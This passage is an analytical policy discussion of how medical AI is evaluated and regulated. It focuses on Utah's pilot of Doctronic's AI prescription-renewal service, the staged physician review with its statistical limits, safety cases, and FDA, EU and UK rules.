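The strictest rule would keep a system off the market until its developer had shown that severe failures are rarer than a fixed rate. Aviation has figures of this kind. In medicine, the groups closest to this view have mostly asked for stronger evidence, a demand that a numerical limit would make precise. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called for tougher requirements in 2024 comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians about an AI prescription service in Utah, oppose letting it work alone until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that this is safe and effective.

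The best argument for a limit is that the company gains from an early release while patients bear the risk. If the regulator sets the limit in advance, nobody can relax it after seeing the results. A widely used system could also injure many people before monitoring detects a problem.

The main objection is the cost of repeating tens of thousands of tests after each significant update. A developer might keep selling an old model to avoid the expense, even if a newer one were safer. The regulator also has to decide what rate of severe failure is acceptable. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be unacceptable in an app that answers questions about hay fever, but a system with the same rate might be a great improvement for people who would otherwise get no treatment for a dangerous illness.

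### Comparison with existing care

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state temporarily waived rules that reserve this work for licensed professionals. Critics objected that the AI didn't have patients' full medical records. In response, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) looked at how people already get refills.

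Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill from their own records without a prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see, and a covering clinician in an ordinary practice may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one. Requiring full records would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services don't meet. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah's adults have no regular doctor, and the requirement would also shut out many of them.

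The office adds that failure to take medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, cites the same number in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. If that share applies to deaths, friction accounts for about 37,500 a year. A renewal service could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle counts being unable to afford the drug as friction.

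The office also acknowledges the main objection to its own argument, which is that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while a text conversation offers neither advantage. Missing records matter most in long-term illness, where the right dose may depend on how a patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed.

Even so, the office concludes that the difference in safety is modest, partly because Doctronic's list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the original list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office mentions kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which it wants a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Its conclusion also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal, but that review ends with the pilot's first phase.

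Whether to release a service can depend on what it is compared with, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a service would handle 100,000 renewals in the coming year, and the choice is between releasing it now and waiting a year for more evidence. Suppose also, using made-up rates, that severe harm follows 2 in 10,000 renewals by a doctor and 50 in 10,000 cases where the patient goes without the medicine. In the middle column, 22% of requests come from people who would otherwise go without, a figure taken from Utah.

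| Severe harm from AI renewals | If all would otherwise see a doctor | If 22% would otherwise go without | If all would otherwise go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 30 more | 76 fewer | 450 fewer |
| 20 in 10,000 | 180 more | 74 more | 300 fewer |
| 120 in 10,000 | 1,180 more | 1,074 more | 700 more |

Each entry is the change in the number of severe harms from releasing the service now. With the best AI and the mixed group of users, delaying release by a year leads to 76 avoidable severe harms, but with the worst AI, the delay prevents more than a thousand.

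The comparator also determines how much testing is enough. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 15,000 renewals without severe harm to show that the AI does no worse than doctors, about 2,400 to show that it matches the mixed group's existing care, and 600 to show that it beats no treatment. Developers may therefore be tempted to choose "no treatment" as the comparator. The 22% is probably too high as well, since people without a regular doctor can still use telehealth or ask a pharmacist.

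A favourable total also may not show who bears the risk. In the case with 76 fewer harms, people who could have seen a doctor suffer about 23 more harms, while people who would have gone without care suffer 99 fewer. Offering the service only to the second group would prevent more harm, but a company has little commercial reason to turn the others away.

### Utah's release in stages

A staged release is meant to let patients benefit while evidence accumulates, rather than wait for it. Doctors check the system most closely at the start, when least is known about it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes each of its agreements with AI companies as "a controlled test".

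Doctronic's patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current prescription. The software checks the details against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. The last column shows the upper bound on the rate of severe failures if reviewers find none.

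| Phase | Renewals reviewed by physicians | When they review | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | 1 in 83 |
| 2 | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 1 in 417, with phase 1 included |
| 3 | 5–10% each month | Afterwards | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 after a year |

The first two rows count one renewal per patient, and the last assumes 10,000 renewals a month. All three assume that the reviewers recognise every severe failure and that the software doesn't change. Under the made-up rates above, finding no severe failures through phase 2 would show that the AI is better than no treatment, but not that it matches the care the mixed group already gets. Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases. If that means 100 reviews instead of 1,000, the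 bound after phase 2 would loosen to about 1 in 117.

The first phase protects its own patients much better than it measures rare failures. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 250 renewals have only a 22% chance of including one. The third phase can detect rarer failures, but slowly. At 10,000 renewals a month and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 12 dangerous renewals a year, and a 5% sample of the year's renewals would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

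The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move on. This is an improvement. If 250 requests had been spread evenly over the 192 drugs on the original list, only about seven would have been for its five blood thinners, and seven clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%. Under the new rule, 250 clean results would bound each group's failure rate at 1 in 83. But the rule counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third, so the results won't be fully independent.

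The office also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. For three of the blood thinners, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, recent operations and interacting drugs before every refill, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes.

#### What the early results show

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed only the disputed cases, and a recommendation counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. This method could not lower the 91% figure, and it raised it to 97%.

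The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations too cautious. Across both kinds of decision, the first reviewer agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The state has told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). That suggests much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors, but it doesn't show how often the AI makes a dangerous mistake.

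Agreement rates are a poor measure of rare harm because they weight every disagreement equally, whether the physician wants a more recent blood test or has spotted a potentially fatal drug interaction. Doctronic's original agreement names its benchmarks but gives no pass marks. In a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires Legion Health to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion can therefore have up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, and this rule alone wouldn't stop it if one of those 13 concerned a lethal error.

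Utah's pilots for diagnosing and treating a few conditions, such as mild acne, have a better rule. They require at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are factors such as pregnancy that must block the AI or bring in a physician. The hard-stop requirement is closer to a zero-failure test, although "hundreds of cases" can still rule out only fairly high failure rates. A severe adverse event also returns the system to full physician review.

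About three months after Doctronic's launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). A clinician still had to authorise every request then, so the record is better evidence about the AI and clinicians together than about the AI alone. An outside team had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, so what patients would lose from a delay is as uncertain as the risk of harm.

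#### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the launch, argues that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. It warns that without one, patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. This harm would be easy to miss when reviewing renewals one at a time, because each might look reasonable by itself. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill, and the two later set up a joint working group.

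A system may also change once people have accepted it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep" because vendors may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original product received. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, nevertheless credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients whom the AI escalates unnecessarily, but the AI would also approve cases it used to send to a physician, and the earlier reviews can't show how safely it handles those on its own.

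Utah is considering several permanent arrangements, including one that resembles a medical licence. Under that arrangement, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues for a licensing framework. But an AI with a dangerous blind spot could repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it, while a newly licensed doctor with that blind spot can treat only so many patients.

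### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers use safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires them for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. Both standards also require a hazard log and a qualified clinician to oversee the work.

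In a safety case, Doctronic might claim that its renewals cause severe harm no more often than existing care does. It could argue that the drug list excludes the most dangerous medicines, that the AI escalates patients with warning signs, that pharmacists can question any renewal, and that monitoring would detect a rise in harm soon enough to stop it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The claim about pharmacists, for example, would need data on how often they catch this AI's mistakes, because a pharmacist who can't see a patient's kidney results may miss the same problem the AI missed.

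This approach suits rare failures because the argument doesn't have to rest on testing alone. If the AI can't prescribe a drug, nobody has to estimate how often it would prescribe it dangerously. Armoundas and Singh recommend most parts of this approach for generative AI devices, including testing at the hospital that will use the device, detailed logs and human oversight. Utah already asks applicants for some of them. Companies with a generative AI product must list their own red-teaming test cases, and after release they send the state monthly data (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*).

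A developer may start from the conclusion that its system is safe and collect evidence to fit it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. A medical AI company with millions of uneventful conversations could easily make the same assumption. An independent reviewer who looks for ways the safety argument could fail offers some protection, provided that the reviewer can see the evidence and block the release.

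### What regulators require

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements for its pilot and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is medical. Labelling, marketing and what the software does are all evidence of intended use, and Armoundas and Singh stress that a disclaimer doesn't settle the matter. Software is typically a device if it recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient, but not if it organises information for someone who can check it. A plan for tapering one patient's seizure drug looks like a treatment recommendation, but the maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended that use.

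Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This compares the new product with an older one rather than with the care that patients would otherwise receive. Armoundas and Singh doubt that such comparisons work well for generative AI, because the data these systems receive keep changing.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting in November 2024, on generative AI devices. It discussed testing before release, risk management and monitoring (FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1*, 2024), and the second day focused on performance after release (FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2*, 2024). The committee's advice doesn't bind companies. It met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health.

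For updates, the FDA allows a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible way to keep evidence current as long as the manufacturer controls the model. A company that builds its device on another firm's LLM can't plan for a change it doesn't know about, so it would need a fixed version of the model or advance notice of changes. The acceptance tests also have to be large enough to detect a rise in rare failures.

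The FDA also asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Stanford HAI (2025), a group of scholars connected with the university's AI institute, replied that companies often avoid regulation of their mental health chatbots by calling them wellness products. The scholars want a trusted outside body to test these chatbots, as a US standards agency already does for face recognition. Companies would have to give testers access to the version the public uses, not just the developer version. The scholars also warn that no existing benchmark is good enough to certify a chatbot as a therapist. A regulator therefore couldn't yet enforce a meaningful numerical limit for such products.

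In the European Union, most medical AI software needs approval from an independent body. The EU's AI Act then treats it as "high risk", which adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028. In the United Kingdom, the medicines regulator has been revising its rules for software and AI. It also runs the AI Airlock scheme, in which companies and regulators work through the problems of particular products. The NHS standards apply in England alongside the device rules.

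None of these general rules sets a maximum rate for rare, severe failures or specifies how many times a tester must repeat the same question. Under the ISO standard for device risk, manufacturers decide which risks are acceptable, within the law. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. But it doesn't specify the thresholds, so a developer could comply by setting one for average accuracy, without estimating how often the system might cause a death.
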